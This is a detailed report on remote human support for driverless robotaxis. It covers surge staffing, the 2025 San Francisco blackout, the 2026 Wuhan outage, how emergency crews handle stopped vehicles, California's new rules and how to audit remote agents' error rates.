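The 26-minute figure is rough because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. If each car drives for 20 minutes between an answer and its next request, the queue stops growing when about 600 cars are stationary, and each waits about eight minutes. The wait is shorter, but 30% of the fleet is stationary at any moment, some of it in the middle of junctions.

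Agents may also take longer to answer in a surge, because a jammed junction is harder to understand than a few traffic cones. If 6,000 requests an hour take two minutes each, the centre needs 200 agents.

### What the staffing models find

Goodall cites an earlier estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. The estimate assumes that each vehicle needs help once every 397 hours of driving, for five minutes each time. The 397 hours is the rate at which Waymo's test cars left automated mode in California in 2018, which is a poor guide to how often a driverless car requests help. On these assumptions, Waymo's 1,600 moving cars would not keep even one agent fully busy. Since Waymo has 70 agents on duty, its cars probably request help much more often, or it keeps a very large reserve.

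Goodall's more useful point is that many vehicles could need a remote driver at the same time. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If they all needed remote drivers at once, the operators for the whole country would be too few to serve Boston alone.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study requests that arrive in batches. In their model, a car that needs help sends out many simulated versions of what might happen next, and a different person answers each one. They set the staff so that demand exceeds capacity only 0.1% of the time, and reach two results:

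- Staffing grows more slowly than the amount of driving, because random peaks partly cancel out in a large fleet. People in Los Angeles drive 2.1 times as many miles as people in Minneapolis, but by one of the paper's measures the city would need only 1.8 times as many operators.
- Staffing grows in direct proportion to the size of the batches. A centre that treats batches as a higher average rate of requests will always have too few people.

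A power cut has a similar effect because it makes many cars request help at nearly the same time. The paper suggests that rapid bursts may behave much like batches, but leaves this for later work. According to a formula in the paper, if 33 agents are busy on average, the standard deviation of the number busy is about six when requests arrive singly and 29 when the same number of requests arrives in batches of 50. Sixty agents would therefore be ample for single requests but often too few for batches.

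In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), the best ratio of remote drivers to trucks depends on the fleet's size, its working hours and how long a truck may wait. The paper also suggests linking centres in different time zones, which would give a city some alert agents during a midnight blackout. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) examines whether one operator can handle several vehicles at once. An operator who switches between vehicles has to work out each scene again, so giving every operator two cars during a surge would not double the centre's capacity.

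### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

The times below come from a Waymo filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

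| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars are crossing them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline about a car in the way of an ambulance |
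| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalls |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Crews had to collect the cars in the remaining stops, including some that had parked out of traffic. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

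Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. Some happened in ordinary congestion or because other people were driving erratically, and only an expert review could show whether each car needed help. The caution is reasonable. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

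The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a car that moved off after three minutes counts the same as one that moved off after 40. Waymo would not say at the March hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved more than one car. In seven incidents, a stationary Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The records undercount the incidents because staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork. The city also accepts that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

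City dispatchers also had to wait on Waymo's emergency hotline, which they called 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

Reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended the service. Stopping new bookings does not move the cars that are already waiting, and a car returning to its depot may have to cross more unlit traffic signals and request remote help more often.

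Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure". That is mostly right, but the software's settings contributed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. It kept them as the fleet grew, although the cars could usually cross a dark signal without help. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) had already described mass strandings and raised the question of what a power cut affecting traffic signals would do.

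### A procedure for the next surge

The triggers in this table are suggestions that a centre would have to test. The order follows from what went wrong in San Francisco.

| Step | When to start | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Requests reach three times their usual level, or one waits two minutes | Alert the incident manager and look for a common cause |
| Mark the area | Several neighbouring signals are dark, or the power company reports an outage | Tell cars inside what to expect, and route others around it |
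| Pause new trips | Requests still wait over two minutes, ten minutes after marking | Close bookings and let riders finish their trips where possible |
| Park vehicles | The queue is still growing | Send empty cars to places chosen beforehand |
| Restart | The power is back and the queue has been empty for 30 minutes | Release cars in small groups |

The warning has to come early because a queue grows quickly. In the invented example, less than five minutes into the surge, 140 cars are already in line and new requests face a two-minute wait. On 20 December, staff could have acted well before that point, because the first traffic signals went dark five hours before the surge. The loss of power at Waymo's own facilities was another clue.

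Marking the blackout area addresses the cause of the requests, because cars can then treat dead signals as four-way stops without human confirmation. Removing that human check is dangerous where police are directing traffic by hand, as they were at some junctions that evening. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned manual traffic control. The centre should exclude those junctions from the four-way-stop instruction and send cars around them.

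Pausing new trips keeps the problem from growing, but the queue shrinks only if enough cars stop sending requests. In the example, 2,000 cars each make three requests an hour. Parking 600 of them reduces the total to 4,200 an hour, the most the agents can answer, so more than 600 must park before the backlog starts to clear. Extra agents also help, but they first have to log in and understand the situation.

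Finding room to park a fleet is hard. At 6 m per car, the 829 cars in San Francisco would have filled 5 km of kerb. An operator needs a list of car parks and wide streets away from fire stations, bus routes and freeway ramps. Parking on the spot is usually better than driving back to a depot through more junctions where the traffic lights are out, and the cars can return in groups later. Waymo says it did this on 20 December.

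While there is a queue, agents should handle vehicles by urgency rather than order of arrival. A car that is blocking a junction or an ambulance should come before one waiting at the kerb, even if the car at the kerb has waited longer. Some staff should answer only the emergency hotline, however long the other queue becomes, because a dispatcher may be calling about the most urgent car.

A restart can cause a second surge of requests if every car sets off at once. Releasing 50 cars every ten minutes would take nearly three hours for 829 cars, but it would let staff pause the releases if requests rose again. The centre should also check that riders' phones, its own network and the depot's chargers are working before it takes bookings.

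### Waymo's changes since the power cut

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a blackout area for its cars. Its incident managers work around the clock and can call on more than 100 specialists. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems.

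The alert and the marking are the two most useful changes because they address the 55-minute delay between the surge and the suspension. But both are designed for dark traffic signals, and an earthquake or a phone network failure would produce different requests, or none. An alert based on the length of the whole queue would therefore be safer. Neither change adds agents, and Waymo declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

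Waymo also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. The city disagrees, with good reason, because vehicles delayed an ambulance and firefighters. The city wants every company to write an emergency plan that grows with its fleet, consult local agencies about it and test it in exercises. Until a large outage occurs, an exercise would be the best evidence that Waymo's new alert works in one.

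In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in six US cities after its cars had driven on flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). On 18 November it tracked an approaching storm and reduced its Bay Area fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), an entry in a register compiled from press reports, still lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere in San Francisco. Acting before the flood was an improvement, but a substation fire would not give Waymo the days of warning that a storm does.

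### A hundred taxis stopped in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes the outage as the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China, and says the police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first stops at 8:57 pm and says the suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops. The police reported no injuries, though there were minor collisions, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of cars hit from behind.

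One rider saw a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the rider pressed the SOS button, was told help was on its way, and eventually got out alone. Another rider, a man surnamed Lu, spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road with trucks passing on both sides. His video, described in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, shows his calls to the car's help line being cut off repeatedly.

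In San Francisco most cars could still drive and were waiting for agents to answer, so faster answers would have freed them. In Wuhan the cars apparently could not continue at all, so more agents would have helped the riders but done little to move the cars. The operator there was short of people who could reach the cars. Ten crews that each need 30 minutes per car take five hours to clear 100 cars. An operator has to plan for enough crews, or arrange for tow companies and other drivers to help.

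It is not clear whether the Wuhan fault was in the cars' software, a central server or the network, and each calls for a different precaution. A company can install new software on a few cars first, so that a bad update cannot stop the whole fleet. If a server or the network fails, each car should still be able to reach the kerb using its own equipment. The help line also needs a separate connection, so that riders can still call when a fault stops the cars.

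China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide after the outage, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The pause stopped fleets from expanding while companies reviewed their systems, but it would not help vehicles already stuck on ring roads.

### Who may stop a fleet

An order to stop a fleet can mean closing bookings, parking the cars or halting every car where it is. Closing bookings by mistake loses some fares, so one incident manager should be able to order it immediately. The same manager should be able to order cars to park. Halting every car in its lane would repeat what happened in Wuhan, so that order should need two people. They should give it only when moving is more dangerous than stopping, for example when a faulty update has made the brakes unreliable.

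A company should write down the conditions for grounding its fleet before it needs them. The day after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise's top executives decided not to ground the fleet. A written rule, such as grounding all cars whose software may cause another serious injury of the same kind, would have left less of the decision to people with a commercial interest in it.

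Public officials in San Francisco had less power than they needed. Mayor Lurie said he called Waymo and asked it to remove its cars, and The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) suggests the company may have suspended service at his request. Waymo attributes the suspension to street conditions. Lurie's text about the fire engine came nine minutes before the suspension, which fits either account. California officials can send companies a message to keep out of an emergency area, but a mayor cannot dependably pause a fleet if he first has to find the chief executive's number.

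The state's powers are stronger but slower. Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars caused a series of obstructions in August 2023, the DMV instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. The California State Assembly explains that under the new rules, the DMV can order a smaller fleet, a smaller area or shorter hours, or require a person in the vehicle. These measures suit a company that keeps having the same failure, but they are unlikely to help on the day of a blackout.

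Giving governments a quick and easy way to stop a fleet also has dangers. Goodall warns that officials could use automated vehicles to lock down a city cheaply, by closing roads on digital maps or jamming the wireless signal. During the hunt for the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013, the authorities asked residents to stay indoors and deployed 19,000 National Guard troops. With driverless cars, officials might need only a few companies to cooperate. Goodall expects that restrictions would be more frequent and last longer if they were cheaper.

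A city should be able to order driverless fleets to pause service in an emergency, but only in a named area and for a few hours. The order should then lapse unless a senior official renews it. It should let cars finish trips already under way, because some riders may be trying to leave the area.

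## Working with emergency crews and moving a stopped vehicle

Once a vehicle with no driver has stopped, someone else has to find out whether anyone is hurt, warn other traffic, phone for help and eventually move the vehicle. Staff in the operations centre can do some of this remotely, but police officers and firefighters often have to do the rest, sometimes while dealing with a much worse emergency.

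### Seven steps after a stop

Following the steps in a fixed order helps an agent under pressure avoid missing one. After a serious crash, two people should share the work so that one can phone for an ambulance while the other talks to the riders.

1. **Check on the riders.** Speak to them through the cabin speakers and look at the video. Tell them whether to stay inside or get out, and on which side.
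2. **Secure the vehicle.** Set the parking brake, switch on the hazard lights and block any restart, including one by the ADS itself.
3. **Call the emergency services.** Give the exact location, the number of people hurt and the type of vehicle. US networks usually send a 911 call to dispatchers near the caller, so an agent in another state needs a direct number for the right city.
4. **Speak to people at the scene.** A bystander can look under the vehicle, where the cameras may have no view. Police and firefighters need to know who they are talking to and what that person can make the vehicle do.
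5. **Decide whether the vehicle may move.** Somebody must confirm that nobody is underneath it or in its path, that it can still drive safely, and that any police or fire commander at the scene agrees.
6. **Send a recovery crew.** Send them as soon as there is doubt about whether the vehicle can leave by itself. Turning a crew back costs much less than having an ambulance wait for one.
7. **Record the event.** Save the video and note each call, order and movement with its time. If the vehicle has moved, record where it first came to rest.

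The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong, because a clear lane does not guarantee a safe exit. The Austin Chronicle reports that a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, Texas, in October 2025 and backed over a hose. The car was still stuck there after the hose filled with pressurised water. An agent who saw only an open road might have told the car to drive on.

### A child hit by a car in Santa Monica

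At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving north at 17 mph in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the east kerb, and the car stopped in its lane almost immediately.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how an agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911 after the collision. The agent later gave the car directions to the kerb, a little north of the crash site, where it waited for the police. The girl had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

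The agent was right to call for help before moving the car. Cruise's car in 2023, by contrast, had moved off by itself with a pedestrian underneath. Moving the car before the police arrived is more debatable. It cleared a lane outside a school at drop-off time, but investigators would have wanted to see the car where it had stopped. The car's cameras and a school security camera had recorded the crash, so little evidence was probably lost.

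The girl had walked to the side of the street where the car was going to pull over to the kerb. Before sending it there, the agent needed to know where she was and whether anyone had come to help her. The NTSB's preliminary account does not cover these checks or give times for the 911 call or the move, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly or carefully the agent worked.

This was also a fairly easy case for remote staff because the car could still drive, there were no riders, and the girl could walk away. If she had been lying in front of the car, an agent could have phoned for help and kept the car still, but somebody at the scene would have had to protect her from traffic.

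### An ambulance blocked in Austin

On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped across the road in front of an ambulance.

The table combines the Austin Chronicle's account of a council hearing with the timings in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, which come partly from a bystander's video.

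| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:58 am | The first 911 call comes in |
| About 2:06 am | The Waymo car blocks the ambulance on Nueces Street |
| 30 seconds into the video | A police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 30 seconds later | The officer gains access and climbs into the front seat |
| Nearly a minute after that | The officer has switched off the ADS and driven the car into a parking garage |
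| Minutes later | Four or five more Waymo cars hold up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe |

Getting through to Waymo and unlocking the car therefore took no more than about 30 seconds in total. The Texas Tribune (2026) likewise reports that the officer drove the car away within a minute and a half of arriving. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. If so, the car had been stuck for less than about a minute before filming began.

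Accounts of the call differ slightly. In CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, the officer appears to talk to the company through the car's external speakers before getting in. ABC13's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* reports that the officer, once inside, told the operator that the car had to move because of an active shooter. He may have contacted the company in more than one way.

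The ambulance took another route. City officials said the delay did not affect any patients, since the first crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. Waymo answered quickly, but its staff advise the automated driving system and do not normally drive, so a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move the car himself.

The second blockage may have been more serious, although the video of the first drew most of the attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and the Waymo cars were blocking it. Crews used hand signals for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after somebody contacted remote assistance. Crews should call the operator as soon as a car does not respond to the first hand signal, and a car that detects someone in uniform waving at it should request help automatically.

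### Keeping other cars away

A company can also keep its vehicles away from an emergency with a *geofence*, a boundary on the digital map that they must not cross. Austin expects companies to close off the area within about 1,000 feet of a major scene. Roger Patterson, the ambulance commander, told the hearing that the area Waymo closed on 1 March was "significantly smaller".

The closure may also have come late. Council member Paige Ellis said about half an hour passed between the dispatchers' request and the closure, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. Waymo replied that it had closed an area as soon as it learned of the incident, then enlarged it as the city provided more information. Both accounts could be true if Ellis was counting the time until Waymo closed the full area. The public cannot check this because Waymo gave officials a detailed account of the event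 but kept it confidential.

Driving takes up little of that half hour. At 25 mph a car covers 1,000 feet in 27 seconds, so if the roads are open, the delay depends mostly on how quickly dispatchers send the request and the company acts on it. A dispatcher should ask for the full radius at once and reduce it later if the incident turns out to be small.

### Proving who is calling

The 27 April 2026 version of Tesla's plan for emergency crews gives a 24-hour phone number and explains how to talk to Tesla staff through the car's two-way link. Callers should have their name, agency, badge number and location ready, along with the car's number plate or identification number. The QR code on a Tesla's windscreen opens the plan. An officer who expects the code to reach a specialist, as it does on a Waymo car, could lose time.

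Companies need to check identities because anyone could claim to be a police officer and ask for a car, but the check takes time. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked crews for over three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification. The entry is a machine-written summary, so its details need confirmation. Still, the problem is likely to recur wherever staff treat every request alike.

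A company could vary its identity checks depending on the request. Staff can see flashing lights and fire hoses through the car's cameras, and that should be enough for them to hold the car still or make it pull over. They should see identification before handing over the controls. A city's dispatch centre could call using a number and password agreed beforehand, so the officer in the road wouldn't have to read out a badge number.

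The Texas Tribune reported that Texas intended to require every operator to file a plan for emergency crews, starting at the end of May 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the stricter rules to cars that had blocked crews. A plan helps only if people have practised it. Austin and San Antonio had trained their crews by March, but Dallas was still working out its procedures a week after Waymo put cars on the city's streets.

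### Disabling and moving a Tesla

Tesla tells crews to first ask its staff to immobilise the car. Crews should then "cage" the car by blocking it in front, behind and at the sides with something its cameras can detect, and chock its wheels. An open door also keeps the car from driving off. If crews cannot contact Tesla, they should cage the car before touching it.

To disable the car completely, a firefighter cuts a wire called the *first responder loop*. This isolates the high-voltage battery from the motor, but the battery still holds its charge. The firefighter makes two cuts and removes the piece between them so that the ends cannot touch.

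If a stopped Tesla is in the way, crews should first ask Tesla's staff to drive it remotely. If that fails, an officer in uniform can show a badge to a camera on the door pillar, and Tesla can release the steering wheel and pedals. If nobody can drive the car, a crew has to tow it.

Remote driving lets the officer continue other duties, but Tesla's remote drivers have hit stationary objects at walking pace. On a crowded street, an officer in the driver's seat has a better view of the people around the car. Both methods need a working connection, because Tesla's staff must either drive the car remotely or release the controls to the officer. During a network failure, crews may have only blocks, chocks, cutting tools and a tow truck.

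Crews also need to know whether the ADS is still active. Tesla's plan tells them to assume it is unless the hazard lights are flashing at about twice the usual rate. But the plan also says that a car with a connection or hardware fault flashes its lights rapidly while it looks for a place to pull over, so a car with rapidly flashing lights may still be driving itself. Crews are safer waiting for Tesla's staff to confirm that the ADS is off, as the plan also instructs.

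### When there is no steering wheel

The officer in Austin could drive the Waymo car away because it had ordinary controls. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) covers a car that normally lacks them. The table compares the Cybercab with the Model Y, Tesla's other robotaxi.

| Task | Model Y | Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to Tesla's staff | By phone or through the cabin | By phone or through speakers and microphones on the outside |
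| Keep the car from driving off | Cage it, chock the wheels, open a door | The same |
| Reach the wire to cut | Under the bonnet, or behind trim by the right rear window | Under the bonnet, or behind panels on the passenger side |
| Open the bonnet with no power | Connect an external supply, such as a jump starter | Connect a 48-volt supply (12 or 16 volts will not work) |
| Drive the car away | An officer can, once Tesla releases the controls | An officer cannot take the wheel |

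Without that last option, crews depend more on the company's staff and the tow truck. The on-screen joystick that riders have found in the Cybercab might help, but only if Tesla gave crews access and trained them to use it.

While the Cybercab has power, crews have to ask Tesla to open the bonnet remotely, and if that fails, Tesla sends a team. Firefighters who cannot wait have to cut into the trim on the passenger side, so they should know in advance where the second wire is. Cutting the low-voltage power also disables the outside speakers and microphones, so a crew that is talking to Tesla through the car should switch to a phone first.

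### Towing a car or guarding a truck

The equipment a recovery crew needs depends on the vehicle model. The Model Y's rear motor generates electricity whenever the wheels turn, so towing the car on its wheels can cause overheating and, in rare cases, a fire. Tesla therefore wants all four wheels off the ground, preferably on a flatbed truck.

To pull the car onto the flatbed, the crew must put it in *tow mode*, which releases the wheels. They must keep the car below 3 mph and move it less than 30 feet. Above 5 mph, the car cancels tow mode and applies the parking brake. Tow mode needs low-voltage power, which the car may not have after a crash, so the crew should also bring wheeled dollies.

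Cutting the wire makes sense if there is a fire or somebody is trapped, but a car that might have driven out of the way will then have to wait for a tow truck. If the only problem is that the car won't move, crews should try the other options before cutting the wire.

When a driverless truck stops on a highway shoulder, nobody is aboard to put out warning triangles behind it. A federal exemption now lets such trucks use beacons mounted on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Nobody has to walk along the road to set up the beacons, but a triangle placed well behind the truck warns drivers earlier, and a tall trailer may hide a light on the cab. Todd Spencer, president of an association of truck drivers who own their vehicles, objected that the exemption relaxes safety standards.

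### California's rules since July 2026

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, sets time limits for some of this work. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers vehicles with no human operator aboard.

| Duty | Time limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever a vehicle is on a public road | A person answers within 30 seconds | How soon the vehicle moves |
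| A two-way voice link at the vehicle | An official reaches a person within 30 seconds | What happens if the vehicle has lost its connection |
| Remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or move it as directed | None | Which of the three staff must be able to do |
| Electronic orders to leave or avoid an area | The company directs its fleet within two minutes | When the last vehicle is out |

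The phone rule addresses a real failure, since San Francisco's dispatchers were stuck on hold during the 2025 power cut. It would have made little difference to the first blockage in Austin, where Waymo answered within about 30 seconds. A limit on how long a vehicle can block the lane would be closer to what an ambulance crew needs, though no company could guarantee meeting it with a vehicle that cannot drive.

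The law joins the three powers of remote staff with "or", so on a literal reading a company would comply even if its staff could only hold a vehicle still. That would not help an ambulance stuck behind it. According to the California State Assembly, the state's detailed rules also require remote assistants to be able to follow instructions from emergency crews and bring the vehicle to a controlled stop.

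If Ellis's half-hour figure is correct, the two-minute rule would have mattered more in Austin. An official can identify the area by a street address or junction, while Tesla asks in its plan for latitude and longitude, which are harder to supply from the middle of a street. Vehicles already inside the area must leave, and the California DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its vehicles break the order. Officials who want to use the system should arrange it early, since a company has 30 business days to give them the details they need.

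Trucks and other commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds do not need a voice link or an override that emergency crews can use, but the phone line and area orders still apply. An officer beside a stopped truck may therefore have to use the phone line and may be unable to move the truck. The DMV can write separate rules for these vehicles.

The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November partly because one of its cars had tried to pass patrol cars on Interstate 280 while they were slowing traffic. It also cited the incidents in construction zones (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

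### Which stops companies must report

California's new immobilization reports should give the first systematic record of stranded vehicles. The DMV had previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. Besides the length of the stop, each report must give:

- the road's speed limit;
- what staff had tried before a person drove the vehicle;
- whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with a scene.

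A stop counts only if a person has to retrieve or drive the vehicle, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* clarifies that this includes a remote driver moving a vehicle without manual controls. If the Austin shooting had happened in California, the car's stop on Nueces Street would have counted because an officer drove the car.

The four or five cars at Sixth and Guadalupe held up ambulances for longer, but they probably would not have counted, since they apparently drove on after remote assistance helped. The Santa Monica car would not have counted either. The reports will therefore show how often advice failed to move a vehicle, but not how long vehicles blocked the road before advice worked. A centre should record every stop in a live lane that lasts more than a minute or two, however it ended.

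As the Assembly describes them, the required contents also do not include the cause of the stop. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and a stop like that needs a different remedy from one caused by a software fault.

California does not appear to have published any results from the reports yet. Its crash figures are not a substitute, because a car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. Austin has a public list of 248 incidents from 2023 to April 2026, including blocked roads and cars that ignored police officers. People submit the entries voluntarily and nobody independently verifies them, so the list is better for finding types of failure than for measuring how often they happen.

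## Deciding whether the human fallback can be remote

Once there is no steward or safety driver on board, the human fallback is someone working remotely over a wireless link. That person can still resolve a standstill or call an ambulance, but cannot prevent a collision that is one second away. A fleet operator therefore has to show that the automated driving system (ADS) can handle on its own every danger that develops too quickly for remote help, and that the operations centre reliably handles the slower ones.

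### What a remote person can do in time

At 30 mph a car travels 13 m in a second. An agent who is not already watching the car could not open its video in that time, and a remote driver who is watching would need the whole second to react. The times in this table are rough.

| Situation | Time before harm | What a remote person can add | What the ADS must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road | 1 or 2 seconds | Nothing | Brake or steer |
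| The car is about to enter a closed road that it has not recognised | A few seconds | Usually nothing | Recognise the closure and stop |
| The connection fails while the car is moving | Varies | Nothing | Reach a minimal risk condition |
| The car has hit something | Seconds, if it moves off again | A look at the cameras and a call to 911 | Detect the impact and stay still |
| A rider collapses | Minutes | A conversation and an ambulance | Keep driving safely and pull over when asked |
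| Cones block the lane and the car has stopped | Minutes, unless it is in somebody's way | An answer, a path or a crew | Wait in a safe place |

Remote help can be unsafe even when there is enough time to give it. The car in Austin was standing still when an agent's wrong answer led it to drive past a school bus.

Advice can also turn a problem that could wait into one that needs an immediate response if it takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain, where the ADS may not avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues want the agent to keep watching there, but an agent who sees a pedestrian step out cannot brake the vehicle directly, and an order to stop may arrive too late. An operator should forbid such advice or limit the vehicle to walking pace, at which even a late order would stop it within about 2 m.

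An operator replaying past interventions by stewards and safety drivers should identify the cases in which the ADS alone would have caused harm and measure how long the hazard was visible beforehand. If it was visible for less than about ten seconds, remote staff would probably not have helped, and the operator has to correct the ADS before removing the steward or safety driver.

### What to audit

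An auditor needs seven measures, and most of them mean little without the mileage, hours or number of attempts behind them.

| Measure | How to count it | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Requests per 1,000 miles, for each type of question | The centre will run short of agents in a surge |
| Answer time | From the vehicle's request to the arrival of the answer, including the queue; the slowest 1% as well as the median | Vehicles block traffic while they wait |
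| Wrong answers | Reviewers check a random sample, plus every answer of the riskiest types | Agents release vehicles that should stay put |
| Lost links | Losses per 1,000 hours of driving, by place and time of day | Some streets are unsuitable |
| Failed stops | Stops that ended in a crash, in a bad place or not at all, as a share of all attempts | The vehicle still needs someone aboard |
| Time to clear the road | From the moment a vehicle blocks a lane until the lane is free, whoever or whatever moved it | Crews are too few or too far away |
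| Missed requests | Errors that the ADS made without asking for help | Remote staff had no chance to prevent them |

Missed requests are the hardest to count because the centre's request log will not contain them. The auditor has to look for them in complaints, police notices, road closure records and replays of ordinary trips.

Operators should test stops before real failures occur, which they can do by deliberately cutting the link, first on a closed track and then with a steward aboard. If 300 such tests all end in a good stop, the failure rate is probably below 1%. In a fleet that loses the link 20 times a day, a 1% failure rate would still produce a bad stop every five days on average.

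The auditor, not the company, should choose which answers to check, and should choose them only after the agents have answered. Reviewers should watch the video without seeing the agent's answer, because the answer might sway them.

### What 3,000 correct answers prove

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, when no errors are found, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of checks, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

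A centre that gives 2,000 answers an hour could therefore still make two errors an hour, or 48 a day. Finding a few errors in the sample raises the limit.

| Errors found in 3,000 answers | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors an hour at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 630 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1 in 390 | 5.2 |

To bring the limit down to one error a day, reviewers would have to check about 144,000 answers without finding a mistake. At a minute each, that would take 2,400 hours.

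Many wrong answers do no harm, because the ADS rejects them or the car just takes a slower lane. If one wrong answer in 100 sends a car into danger, two wrong answers an hour would lead to one dangerous move about every 50 hours. An operator also needs to know the share of wrong answers that lead to danger, and can estimate it by recording what each car did after a wrong answer.

Random samples are poor at catching errors on rare questions. If one answer in 1,000 concerns a school bus, a sample of 3,000 will include only about three of them, so reviewers should check every answer of that kind. Reviewers will also miss some errors. If they spot only 80%, a clean result on 3,000 answers puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1 in 800.

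The same error rate matters less in a small fleet. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial that produces 20 answers an hour would average one error every 50 hours. An operator might reasonably accept that while crews are close by, but it would have to check many more answers before expanding to thousands of vehicles.

### The intervention rates that companies withhold

Outsiders cannot do these calculations for any US fleet, because all seven developers that Senator Edward Markey questioned refused to tell his office how often agents help their vehicles. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure "confidential business information", and Tesla did not address the question in its reply, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

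A rival could use the rate to estimate how mature the software is and how many staff the service needs, which is a good reason to keep it from rivals but not from regulators. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that exemptions in public records law protect confidential business information, and that outside experts who review a company's safety evidence must keep that evidence secret.

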